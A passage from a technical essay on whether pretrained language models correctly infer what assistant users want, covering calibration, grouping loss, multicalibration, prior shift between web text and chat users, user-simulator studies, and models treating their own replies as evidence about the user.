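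Nakkiran and colleagues tested a weaker kind of calibration than this, because theirs pools all forecasts with the same confidence, regardless of the predicted class. Suppose a model gives a narrow remark 69% after some messages and a broad remark 69% after an equal number of others. If the narrow forecasts are right 79% of the time and the broad ones 59%, the model is right 69% of the time overall and passes the test. But its implied belief in C is about 14 percentage points too low in both sets.

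Confidence calibration also concerns only the probability of the most likely class. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) points out that the smaller probabilities may still be miscalibrated. An assistant that gives the right probability to the most common intent could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten about the probability of a harmful intent that one sender in a thousand has.

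The experiments also compared the sampled answers with correct answers. Unlike a user's wish, a correct answer, such as the capital of France, doesn't depend on who is asking. In the training text, someone other than the requester usually writes the reply. Suppose 70% of writers want C, but forum members correct the errors 85% of the time because a rewrite is more work. If we draw 50 replies from a calibrated base model and sort them into corrections and rewrites, we should expect about 85% corrections. That share would match the forum's replies but would be higher than the share of writers who want C.

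Other studies confirm that agreement among a model's replies can be a misleading measure of uncertainty. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) gives the example of a request for an over-the-counter headache drug. Of 18 correct responses, 6 named acetaminophen and 12 named ibuprofen. Measuring agreement would treat this split as a sign of uncertainty, even though both answers are correct.

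The opposite can happen when a question is ambiguous. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that models may settle on an arbitrary interpretation and answer with apparent confidence. For a post-trained 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, measured uncertainty was lower on ambiguous questions than on questions it got wrong. This is a reason not to treat 50 similar replies as evidence that 50 users would want the same thing, though it doesn't contradict the findings on base models.

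The theory also requires the test questions to come from the training distribution, but nobody trains a base model only on trivia or only on school mathematics. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore need the model to be locally optimal on each dataset separately. They assume it is if the dataset resembles a reasonably large part of the training text. They would expect TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, to be an exception.

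Requests to fix a pasted paragraph could be too rare for this assumption to apply. If so, correcting a model's wrong belief about them would hardly lower the average loss, and training might not have done it.

### One forecast for two kinds of request

Even a model that is calibrated on requests as a whole may be wrong about every particular kind of request. Suppose two kinds are equally common, one with paragraphs from job applications and the other with paragraphs from short stories. C is what 90% of writers want for the job applications and 30% want for the short stories. A careful reader could distinguish the two kinds by their text, but the model cannot, so it gives C a probability of 0.6 for both. Overall, 60% of the writers want C, so the model is perfectly calibrated, but its probability is 30 percentage points too low for the job applications and 30 too high for the short stories.

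No rule that looks only at the forecasts can help, because it would replace both forecasts of 0.6 with the same number. The model is therefore locally loss-optimal. If the writer's next remark fully reveals the intent, the average loss is 0.673 nats, against 0.468 for a model that can tell the kinds apart. The difference of 0.205 nats is what Perez-Lebel and colleagues call grouping loss. They use a known decomposition of proper losses to divide the total:

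$$\underbrace{0.673}_{\text{loss}} = \underbrace{0}_{\text{miscalibration}} + \underbrace{0.205}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{0.468}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

The forecast's error affects the choice of reply. With a forecast of 0.6, an assistant that acts on the more likely intent corrects every writer's errors, which suits 90% of the first kind of writer but only 30% of the second. The forecast is also calibrated only for this mix of the two kinds.

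If the two kinds of request were identical as text, 0.6 would be the correct probability of C given the message. In the example, the text contains information that distinguishes the two kinds, but the model doesn't use it.

Grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody knows the true probability for each case. Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide the cases that received the same score into regions and compare how often the event happens in each. This gives a lower bound, since it misses differences within a region. With this method they found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language networks, particularly when the test data differed from the training data. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) then reported substantial grouping loss in language models' confidence in their answers, with clear differences between questions about popular and obscure subjects.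 Neither study looked at intents.

### Calibration within every group

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed a stronger requirement called multicalibration. A predictor is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if it is approximately calibrated within each of them, even where they overlap. The paper was motivated by fairness. For example, a lender might give everyone in a poor community the community's average probability of repaying a mortgage. These forecasts would be calibrated for the community as a whole but would hurt the members who could easily repay.

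One common definition describes each group by a function $c$, which is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. It requires that, for every group in the collection,

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(x, f(x))\,(y - f(x))\big]\,\big| \le \gamma$$

In the example of two kinds of request, let $c$ pick out the first kind. The left-hand side is $0.5 \times (0.9 - 0.6) = 0.15$, so the model fails for any tolerance $\gamma$ below 0.15. Because the error is multiplied by the group's share of requests, a group that makes up 1% of requests passes at a tolerance of 0.01, however wrong the forecasts for it are.

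The choice of groups determines how demanding multicalibration is. If there is only one group and it contains every input, multicalibration is ordinary calibration. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) notes the other extreme, where each input is its own group and the predictor has to give the true probability for every input. Between these extremes, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require calibration on groups that are large enough and that a computation of limited complexity can identify from the available data.

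*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) describes a version of local optimality for multicalibration. Under squared error, a predictor has low multicalibration error exactly when replacing its forecasts with those of an alternative from a given class would not reduce the loss. The adjustment can now depend on the message as well as the forecast, so it can assign 0.9 to a job application and 0.3 to a short story. Nakkiran and colleagues sketch a similar extension of their theory. A base model should be calibrated on each of two subpopulations if it can easily predict its own answers and identify which subpopulation a prompt belongs to, as it can with trivia and mathematics. The model that gave 0.6 to both kinds of request is, by construction, not calibrated on each kind separately.

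Larger networks can distinguish more kinds of request, and *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem to this effect. A network with the lowest squared loss for its size is multicalibrated, with tolerance $\sqrt{\alpha}$, on all the groups that a network with $k$ nodes can identify, except at no more than $(k+2)/\alpha$ sizes. The paper extends this result to other proper losses, including cross-entropy. Nakkiran and colleagues cite this weaker statement to support their assumption about pretraining.

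The proof relies on attaching a small network to a larger one. If the larger network is miscalibrated on some group, adding a $k$-node network that detects the group and corrects the forecast lowers the loss by more than $\alpha$. The best loss at the slightly larger size must then be noticeably lower than at the original size. Since the squared loss lies between 0 and 1, such drops cannot happen at many sizes.

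The theorem is useful for common groups. With $k = 98$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, there are at most 10,000 unlucky sizes, and at any other size the average forecast for a group that makes up half of the requests is within 20 percentage points of the truth. The guarantee becomes empty for rare groups. Getting within 5 points for a group that makes up one in 10,000 contexts requires a tolerance of 0.000005, which raises the number of possible unlucky sizes to four trillion and could include every size a developer might choose. Błasiok and colleagues also stress that their theorem assumes the network's loss is nearly the lowest possible for its size, and does not cover the algorithms developers use to train networks.

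A developer could instead adjust the model after training. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an algorithm that makes any predictor multicalibrated without reducing its accuracy, by repeatedly finding a group on which it is wrong and correcting the forecasts there. The algorithm needs examples with known outcomes, which are easy to get for trivia. To get them for intents, the developer would have to find out what people wanted, for instance by asking. About 400 honest answers are enough to estimate the share of C writers in one kind of request to within 5 percentage points, 95% of the time, so checking a thousand kinds separately would take about 400,000.

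## People who write on the web and people who ask assistants

Asking people what they wanted shows whether a model is right about the people who answer. A developer can ask an assistant's users but can hardly track down strangers who posted requests on forums years ago, and the two groups may want different things. So a model that matches its training text exactly can be right about the forum posters and wrong about the users. More data or a larger network would not solve this, and the earlier limit on how much harm rare errors can do in deployment doesn't apply, because the same message now comes from a different mix of people.

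### The same message from a different mix of people

So far, people who want errors corrected (C) and people who want a rewrite (R) have been equally likely to write "Can you fix this paragraph?" Suppose instead that people who want C use the word "fix" more often. In the training text, half of the people who want help with a paragraph want C and half want R, but 70% of those who write this message want C, so a perfect model has an implied belief of 70% that the writer wants C. Among the assistant's users, only 20% of the people who want help with a paragraph want C, perhaps because their word processors already catch the typos.

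Statisticians call this a prior shift. The intents have become more or less common, but people with a given intent still word it in the same way. Write $p$ for the training text and $u$ for the users. If wording habits are unchanged, then $u(x \mid i) = p(x \mid i)$, and Bayes' rule for the users is

$$u(i \mid x) = \frac{u(i)\,p(x \mid i)}{\sum_{i'} u(i')\,p(x \mid i')}$$

Bayes' rule for the training text can be rearranged to $p(x \mid i) = p(i \mid x)\,p(x)/p(i)$. Substituting this into the formula makes $p(x)$ cancel, which leaves

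$$u(i \mid x) = \frac{p(i \mid x)\,\dfrac{u(i)}{p(i)}}{\sum_{i'} p(i' \mid x)\,\dfrac{u(i')}{p(i')}}$$

Marco Saerens, Patrice Latinne and Christine Decaestecker gave this correction for classifiers in a 2002 paper. They were concerned with training data whose proportions are artificial, as when a medical study recruits as many sick people as healthy ones. The correction multiplies the model's probability for each intent by that intent's base rate among users, divides by its base rate in the training text, and rescales the results to add up to one.

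For C this gives $0.7 \times 0.2/0.5 = 0.28$, and for R it gives $0.3 \times 0.8/0.5 = 0.48$. The correct probability of C is therefore $0.28/0.76$, or 36.8%, about 33 percentage points below the model's 70%. If the user's next remark fully reveals the intent, the model's average loss on that remark is 0.234 nats above the minimum for these users, even though its KL divergence on the training text is zero.

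Whether the error in the 70% estimate matters depends on which replies the assistant can give. With the values assumed earlier, only correcting mistakes averages 0.56 among these users and only rewriting averages 0.71. If those were the only options, an assistant that relied on the 70% would choose to correct, which is the worse reply. But a correction followed by a suggested rewrite is the best reply at both 37% and 70%, so an assistant that could give it would choose it with either figure.

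More evidence narrows the gap. Suppose the rest of the message contains independent clues, such as a remark that the paragraph sounds flat, and an R writer is three times as likely as a C writer to include each one.

| Clues favouring R | Model's belief in C | Right belief in C for these users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 36.8% |
| 1 | 43.8% | 16.3% |
| 2 | 20.6% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 8.0% | 2.1% |

After three clues, the gap has shrunk from 33 points to 6. A detailed message therefore makes the base rates less important, provided its clues agree. If one clue favours R three to one and another favours C three to one, the gap is 33 points again.

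In terms of odds, the error never shrinks. The odds of C against R are four times too high in every row of the table, because the clues multiply both sets of odds by the same amount. If the odds differ by a factor of $k$, the largest possible gap between the two beliefs is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k}-1}{\sqrt{k}+1}$$

When $k$ is 4, this is one third, so the bare message is close to the worst case. A constant factor can matter a great deal for rare but harmful intents. In the earlier example, one sender in 1,000 would misuse the reply, and the average value was about −9. If only one user in 20,000 would misuse it, the average is about +0.5, and refusing would be a mistake.

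### Estimating base rates from unlabelled messages

The correction requires the base rates of intents among users, but nobody has labelled the users' messages with intents. Saerens and his colleagues also gave a procedure for estimating these base rates without labels. It starts with the training base rates and averages the model's beliefs over all the new messages. It then uses that average as the new base rates, corrects every belief accordingly, and averages again, repeating until the numbers stop changing. Each round makes the observed messages more probable under the estimated base rates.

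Suppose users ask an assistant to either "fix" or "improve" a paragraph. In the training text, 70% of C writers say "fix", and so do 30% of R writers. If users have the same habits and 20% of them want C, then 38% of their messages will say "fix". The model's uncorrected belief in C is 70% after "fix" and 30% after "improve", for an average of 45.2%. Using that average as the new base rate lowers the estimate to 41.2%, and after many more rounds it settles at the correct 20%, without the developer having to ask users what they want.

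This works only if users have the same wording habits as forum writers. Suppose instead that half of the users want C, but both kinds of user say "fix" less often than forum writers did, with rates of 50% for C and 26% for R. Again, 38% of the messages say "fix", and the procedure again settles on 20% as the share of users who want C. Among these users, the true share of C after "fix" is $0.25/0.38$, or 66%. The original belief of 70% was 4 points too high, while the corrected belief of 36.8% is 29 points too low. The developer would have done better to leave the model alone, but could not detect the mistake from the message counts.

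If habits may have changed, the formula needs another factor:

$$u(i \mid x) \;\propto\; p(i \mid x)\;\frac{u(i)}{p(i)}\;\frac{u(x \mid i)}{p(x \mid i)}$$

The last ratio compares how often users and training authors with the same intent send this message. Knowing it for every message would amount to a complete model of how users write.

People probably explain less when they ask an assistant than when they post on a forum. Someone who posts on a forum may wait hours for a reply and has to interest a stranger, so they have good reason to explain what they want. An assistant answers within seconds, and a follow-up takes almost no effort. *WildChat* (2024), which introduced a log of about a million conversations with ChatGPT models on a free public service, reports that users' prompts are often not explicit and need more than one exchange. One prompt in the log is only a phrase about buying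 a junkyard car that hasn't run since 1975. The person might want to know whether it is a good idea, what to check, or how to get the car running.

Even if people with the same intent write the same way on the web and to an assistant, the correction requires a list of possible intents and their base rates in the training text. A classifier's developer can get both from the labelled training examples, but a language model's developer has neither because the training text isn't labelled by intent.

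### Prompts unlike anything in the training text

A perfect predictor's base rate for C depends on its whole context so far, because it uses the mix of intents in documents that resemble that context. A developer's note that most users are novelists revising drafts may therefore move it some way towards R without any explicit correction.

A prompt written for an assistant may resemble almost nothing in the training text. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Sang Michael Xie and colleagues, 2021) analyses one such case, the prompts used for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. A typical prompt lists several unrelated questions, each followed by its answer, and ends with a new question. Ordinary documents rarely jump between unrelated items like this, so the whole prompt is very improbable as web text.

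In their theory, each training document comes from a hidden concept, which determines how the text moves from one word to the next. All the examples in a prompt share one of these concepts. A perfect predictor starts with the base rates of the concepts in the training text and updates them with every example. If each example favours the right concept over a rival by $d$ nats on average, then after $n$ examples

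$$\frac{\text{weight on the rival}}{\text{weight on the right concept}} \approx \frac{p(\text{rival})}{p(\text{right})}\,e^{-nd}$$

A clue that favours R three to one adds $\ln 3$, or 1.10 nats, to the log-odds of R. Two such clues outweigh the factor of 4 in the paragraph example, and seven would outweigh a factor of 1,000. Base rates from the web can therefore be badly wrong for a task and still do little harm once the prompt contains enough examples.

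The unnatural joins between examples add an error, because a predictor may treat them as evidence too. Suppose each clue favours R three to one, but its join to the preceding text happens to favour C two to one. Each clue then gives net evidence of 1.5 to one for R. After three clues, the model's belief in C is 41%, against 8% without the joins. If each join favoured C by more than three to one, adding clues would make the belief worse. The theorem therefore requires the evidence in each example to outweigh the error from the joins.

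Xie and colleagues tested the theory by pretraining small networks on artificial text with a few hidden concepts. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. They failed to learn from the examples when the concept behind them was absent from the training text. The theory therefore explains how evidence can overcome a low base rate, but only when that rate is above zero.

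The theorem is less reassuring for everyday requests. A user who sends one short message provides no worked examples, so the model's guess about what they want still depends mostly on the web's base rates. In a longer conversation, the user may change their mind, but the theorem assumes a single concept throughout. The theorem also covers only the most likely answer, while an assistant needs the probabilities too when deciding whether to ask a clarifying question.

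### What people ask assistants for

There are good data on broad categories of use for at least one large assistant, ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classifies one message from each of about 1.1 million randomly sampled conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. To protect privacy, a language model classified the messages, with up to ten earlier messages as context, and no researcher read them. In the main classification, 49% of messages were "asking" (requests for information or advice), 40% were "doing" (requests for some output, such as a rewritten email), and 11% were "expressing" (messages that request neither).

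These shares depend on the setting. Among work-related messages, 56% were "doing" and 35% were "asking". OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, which uses newer data, likewise reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it. Both studies cover only free and paid individual plans. OpenAI notes that its newer data exclude enterprise accounts and the coding product Codex, so they probably underrepresent business and technical use.

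The mix of messages also changes over time. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the work-related share fell from 47% to 27%. Writing tasks fell from 36% of messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later, while requests for information rose from 14% to 24%. A developer who had corrected for the 2024 mix would have needed to correct for a different one in 2025.

None of this gives the base rates for C and R, because both count as doing and both fall into the same narrower category, editing or critiquing text that the user provides, which makes up 10.6% of messages. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that they never observe the true intent. Their classifiers correlated highly with human judgements on public conversations, but the human judges also had only the text to go on, so they and the classifiers could have misread the same ambiguous messages.

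Results from public chat logs differ. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) applied OpenAI's classification to a larger release of WildChat and to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations from a demonstration site and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models. Here are eight of the 23 categories, as percentages of conversations.

| Type of request | ChatGPT | WildChat | LMSYS |
|---|---|---|---|
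| Editing or critiquing the user's text | 10.6 | 13.2 | 6.5 |
| Programming | 4.2 | 8.8 | 13.2 |
| Specific facts | 18.3 | 8.7 | 13.5 |
| Greetings and small talk | 2.0 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Teaching and tutoring | 10.2 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| Writing fiction | 1.4 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| How-to advice | 8.5 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Health, fitness and personal care | 5.7 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

Across all 23 categories, about 32% of the conversations in either public log would have to change category to match ChatGPT's distribution. The two public logs differ from each other by about 26%. Chang and colleagues say the public logs differ from ChatGPT because they came from unrestricted public access to models instead of a commercial product.

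Differences this large can change what a model should believe about a request. Suppose someone pastes the opening of a short story and writes nothing else. They may want it edited or continued. If people with either aim are equally likely to send such a message, the table's base rates for editing and writing fiction give a probability that this person wants an edit of 88% for ChatGPT, 69% for WildChat and 48% for LMSYS. A developer who used a public log to correct a model for a commercial product could therefore be wrong by 40 percentage points.

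Usage also differs between commercial assistants. *Clio* (2024), an analysis of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, found that their distribution differed significantly from those of the public logs WildChat and LMSYS. Many WildChat users wanted prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and many LMSYS users were testing the models' limits. Chatterji and colleagues report a 4.2% share for programming, compared with 33% of work-related conversations in a study of Claude. They attribute the difference partly to the assistants having different users and partly to the Claude study including only conversations that might involve a work task.

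### Requests on the web

The correction also needs the base rates in the training text, for which there is much less evidence. Chang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They searched a large web collection for step-by-step procedures, looking at 140,000 pages in each of several formats. A language model could extract a procedure from 87% of the tutorials and how-to guides, and from 49% of the pages from question-and-answer forums. The web evidently contains a lot of the kind of advice that people want from assistants.

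It is harder to tell from these pages what anyone was asking for. Tutorial writers usually guess what readers will want to know instead of answering someone's question. On a forum page someone did ask a question, but the extracted procedure generally comes from the person who answered. The researchers were looking for usable procedures and did not record the intents behind the questions. They also chose the pages to cover 14 topics evenly, so these percentages don't describe the web as a whole.

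Ideally, someone would sort web requests and assistant requests into the same intent categories. Researchers have used shared categories across chat logs. *WildSEEK* (2026) applies one set of user intents to four chat datasets, and *ShareChat* (2025) sorts publicly shared conversations with five chatbots into seven topic groups. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, compare seven datasets but deliberately exclude conversations between people, such as Reddit discussions. These studies estimate $u(i)$ for broad categories but don't provide a matching estimate of $p(i)$ to divide by.

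Suh and Chang provide a useful test of whether the same intents come with the same wording. They took 50,000 English conversations from each of seven datasets, removed telltale markers such as privacy tags, and replaced every assistant reply with a placeholder. They then trained a simple classifier on the internal representations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to identify which dataset a conversation came from. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. It correctly identified 86% of the conversations in one dataset by paid crowdworkers, the highest share for any dataset. In post-training, crowdworkers like these form a third population besides web authors and users.

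Differences in topic and purpose explain only a small part of this. For three pairs of datasets, the researchers selected conversations so that both datasets had the same mix of purposes, topics, kinds of follow-up and message lengths. The classifier's accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points, to between 75% and 83%; guessing would give 50%.

If people with the same intent wrote alike everywhere, and if these categories captured their intents, accuracy should have fallen to about 50%. So either people in different logs word the same intents differently, or their intents differ in ways the categories miss, as C and R do. The prior-shift formula doesn't apply in the first case, and in the second it needs base rates for much finer categories than anyone has measured. The datasets are all chat logs, and two of them are releases of the same log, so chat logs may well differ more from forum posts than these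 datasets differ from each other.

### Predicting what users write

Developers increasingly use language models to simulate users, because tests with real people are slow and expensive. Studies of these simulated users measure how well models predict the people who write to assistants. In the three studies below, the simulator usually receives a goal, and the researchers compare what it writes with what people write. The studies therefore test wording and behaviour for a given goal, $u(x \mid i)$, and provide little evidence about how common each goal is.

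Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained models to write the user's side of a conversation. They removed near-duplicates from WildChat's English conversations and fine-tuned Llama base models on about 344,000 of the rest. They split the data by person, so the test set contained only people who were not in the training data. GPT-4o wrote a short summary of the user's goal for each conversation. The researchers then measured perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy, on real users' messages from the WildChat test set and from PRISM, a separate dataset of 8,011 conversations.

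| Model | WildChat, no goal given | WildChat, goal given | PRISM, no goal given | PRISM, goal given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 98.29 | 48.13 | 89.98 | 40.86 |
| Llama 3 8B, post-trained as an assistant | 26.19 | 21.40 | 40.25 | 36.29 |
| UserLM-8b, the base model fine-tuned on users | 5.60 | 4.33 | 14.92 | 7.42 |

When no goal is given, the base model's loss on WildChat users is 2.87 nats per token higher than the fine-tuned model's. The base model's KL divergence from these users' messages must be at least that large, since the fine-tuned model's loss cannot be below the entropy of the messages. On PRISM, the divergence must be at least 1.80. The fitted curves for Chinchilla put that model's divergence from its training text at roughly 0.2 nats per token. The models and their tokenizers differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap between the populations looks much larger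 than the error left over from pretraining.

The prompt format probably accounts for a good part of the gap in perplexity, so not all of it reflects differences between people. Fine-tuning also teaches a model the format of a chat, which may be unfamiliar to a base model. The base model with only about a billion parameters had a perplexity of 37.68 on WildChat, much better than the 98.29 of its larger relative, although larger models normally predict text better. Even so, fine-tuning the base models on user messages gave lower perplexity than fine-tuning the post-trained versions, perhaps because the base models had kept more of the variety of human writing.

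Giving the fine-tuned model a summary of the user's goal lowers its loss on PRISM by 0.70 nats per token. This is evidence that goals affect what users write, which must be true for any inference from text to intent. But GPT-4o wrote the summaries after reading the whole conversation, including the messages that the model then had to predict, so they describe the goal that the text revealed and leave out any wish that the user never expressed.

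Naous and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned model, UserLM-8b, with assistants instructed to act as users. The assistants often slipped back into their usual role. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure. GPT-4o, acting as the user, then answered its own question about 61% of the time, compared with 6% for UserLM-8b.

The choice of simulator also affected how capable an assistant appeared. The researchers tested GPT-4o as the assistant in simulated conversations about 65 mathematics and programming tasks. Its average score was 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They attribute the drop to UserLM-8b simulating users more realistically, by revealing requirements at varying speeds and adding new ones during the conversation.

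Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt part of that interpretation. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, they had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order, with the same AI agent. Each participant played a customer whose goal was described in a written instruction. The researchers then gave the same tasks to 31 user simulators and combined six measures to score how similar each was to people, from 0 to 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while one group of participants scored 92.7 when compared with another.

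UserLM-8b scored 62.0, below GPT-4o's 71.2, and sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8b and the other three specialised simulators than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complex instructions rather than to greater realism. The same weakness could have lowered GPT-4o's score in the mathematics and programming tasks, which had no conversations with real people for comparison.

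Most of the general-purpose models erred in the other direction. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29% for people. Simulators also tended to give all the relevant details at once, while a real customer might begin by asking for help with a return and giving only a first name. An assistant that expected users to behave like these simulators would overestimate how much the first message reveals about what someone wants.

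The participants in this study were role-playing, and most were English speakers in the United States. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with people who had come to a chatbot for their own reasons. The researchers took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, gave each user's goal to 24 simulators, and had the simulators talk to a fixed assistant. A language model described how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests, gave context and responded to replies. The researchers grouped similar descriptions into 500 clusters and computed the KL divergence between the real and simulated distributions over those clusters.

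To find out how much divergence to expect by chance, they matched each conversation with one in which a different real user had a similar goal. The divergence between these two sets of real users was 0.025 for coding and 0.016 for writing. For GPT-5.4, one of the closest general-purpose simulators, it was 0.261 for coding and 0.482 for writing. Every simulator did worse on writing, the category that would include requests to fix a paragraph. UserLM-8b did best on writing, at 0.392, but it had trained on WildChat, so this score may make it look better than it is. On the coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed behaviours such as terse, businesslike messages and overproduced others such as thanks, greetings and enthusiasm.

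These figures depend on how the researchers described behaviour. When they compared the raw conversations, the divergences were low for every simulator, because real and simulated users talked about the same subjects in similar words. Mehri and colleagues regard that similarity as superficial. A separate test supports this view, since a simple classifier given the descriptions could tell real users from simulated ones at least 90% of the time. In a check on the clusters, 15 people saw three descriptions at a time and picked out the one from a different cluster 87% of the time.

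The simulators' goals came from the real conversations, so the simulators had the right mix of goals and differed from real users in how they pursued them. If the models' beliefs about users are wrong in the same way, correcting the base rates alone would leave a substantial error.

Most of the simulators in these studies are post-trained assistants, so their failures are weak evidence about pretraining. A model trained to give polite, cooperative and well-organised replies will probably write user messages in the same style. In a preliminary experiment on the writing tasks, Mehri and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 base model with its post-trained version, and the base model was closer to real users on all three measures. One pair of small models is limited evidence, but the result suggests that pretraining had captured some of the variety among users and that later training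 had reduced it.

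## When the model treats its own replies as evidence about the user

Even if pretraining had perfectly captured an assistant's users, including how common each intent is and how they word it, the assistant could still go wrong from its second turn on, because the conversation then contains text that the model wrote. In the training text, people wrote the replies, and some of them knew things about the person they were answering that the text didn't include. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Shaking the foundations* that a model that predicts such text correctly can draw false conclusions from its own replies, which they call delusions.

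### Replies from people who knew more

Take "Can you fix this paragraph?" again, where 70% of the people who send the message want the errors corrected (C) and 30% want a rewrite (R). Suppose that every reply in the training text comes from someone who has already talked the paragraph over with the writer. These informed repliers do what the writer wants 90% of the time. The share of rewrites among their replies is

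$$0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.34$$

If one of these threads contains a rewrite, the writer probably wanted one. Bayes' rule gives R a probability of $0.27/0.34$, or 79%. This inference is correct for the training text, and a model at the minimum loss makes it.

When the same model works as an assistant, it sees only the user's message, and it samples a rewrite 34% of the time. That rewrite looks just like one from an informed replier, so the model's predictions about the user's next remark then imply a 79% belief in R. The correct belief is still 30%, because the user has said nothing new.

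If the model samples a correction instead, its belief in C rises from 70% to 95%. The error makes the model too sure of whichever intent it acted on, but it doesn't favour either intent overall, because the model's belief in R, averaged over both replies, stays at 30%.

The user's next message can correct some of this error. Assume the rates of narrow remarks are the same as before, 90% for C users and 20% for R users, regardless of the model's reply.

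| Conversation so far | Model's belief in R | Correct belief in R |
|---|---|---|
| The message alone | 30% | 30% |
| The model writes a rewrite | 79% | 30% |
| The user makes a narrow remark | 46% | 9% |
| The user makes another narrow remark | 16% | 2% |

The rewrite makes the odds of R nine times too high, and, as with wrong base rates, later remarks don't shrink that factor. The problem is worse for users who reveal little about their intent. Suppose a user only ever types "continue", and the model treats each of its own replies as new evidence from someone who knows what the user wants. Its belief will drift towards certainty in R in 30% of conversations and in C in the rest, regardless of what the user wants. It will end up certain of the wrong intent 42% of the time, whereas always assuming C would be wrong only 30% of the time.

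A model can treat its own replies as evidence about the user even when the conversation looks exactly like a training document and the model's KL divergence from the training text is zero. By contrast, the errors that build up in long generations arise when a model drifts into text unlike its training data.

### Conditioning and intervening

Ortega and colleagues explain the error with a game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model trained on records of these games, without being told where the prize was, learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model then picks a box at random, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the chance of finding one is 50%.

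The location of the prize is a confounder, a hidden common cause of the expert's choice and of what the box turns out to contain. In a conversation, the writer's intent plays this role, because it affects both an informed person's reply and the writer's next remark. Write $a$ for the reply and $y$ for that remark. A reader of the training text should condition on both:

$$p(i \mid x, a, y) \;\propto\; p(i \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, i)\; p(y \mid x, a, i)$$

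The middle factor is the evidence that the reply provides about the intent. If the model chose the reply without knowing the intent, that factor has to go. In the theory of causality, setting a quantity from outside, so that its usual causes no longer affect it, is an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$:

$$p(i \mid x, \mathrm{do}(a), y) \;\propto\; p(i \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, a, i)$$

The last factor still contains $a$. An assistant must remember that it rewrote the text, because "that's too much" means something different after a rewrite than after two corrected commas. But it should not treat the rewrite as evidence that the user wanted one.

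Ortega and colleagues compared the two rules on a gambling problem with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. They modeled an expert who plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%, then used the model to choose machines for 20 rounds, three times with each rule. With conditioning, the model settled on the best machine in one run. In another, it chose the same bad machine in 19 rounds, though that machine paid out only five times. With intervention, the model was choosing the best machine almost every time by the end of all three runs.

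Three runs per rule is very few, but the arithmetic supports the result. Under conditioning, choosing a machine multiplies by 6 the odds that it is the best, relative to any machine not chosen. A failure to pay out divides those odds by only 3, so a losing play still doubles them.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) relates this to a known problem in training cars to imitate drivers. When a driver brakes for a hazard, a dashboard light turns on. A system that sees the light but misses the hazard may learn to brake because the light is already on.

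### Training with an informed expert

As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose changing how the model learns about replies. The model samples its own reply, which goes into the conversation. An expert who knows the hidden intent then reveals what they would have written, and training applies the cross-entropy loss to the expert's reply. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching, because the expert's reply is used only for training and the conversation continues from the model's reply. The loss on the user's messages stays the same as in pretraining.

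In the example, the model chooses its rewrites during this training without knowing the user's intent, so 70% of them go to C users and 30% to R users. A model that raised its belief in R after its own rewrite would predict the expert's next reply badly. Training therefore teaches the model not to treat its own rewrite as evidence of the user's intent.

This requires an expert who knows what each user wants and can respond to whatever the model has just written. Recorded conversations are not enough. Suppose a record contains the message, a correction and the writer's thanks, but the model samples a rewrite instead. The writer was thanking someone for a correction, so the record doesn't show how they would have responded to a rewrite. A trainer could switch to a record in which the reply was a rewrite, but 79% of those writers wanted R, which brings back the false correlation. Ortega and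 colleagues stress that more data would not help, and leave learning from records alone as an open problem. Later training on whole conversations may supply some of what is missing.

### When the replier knew nothing extra

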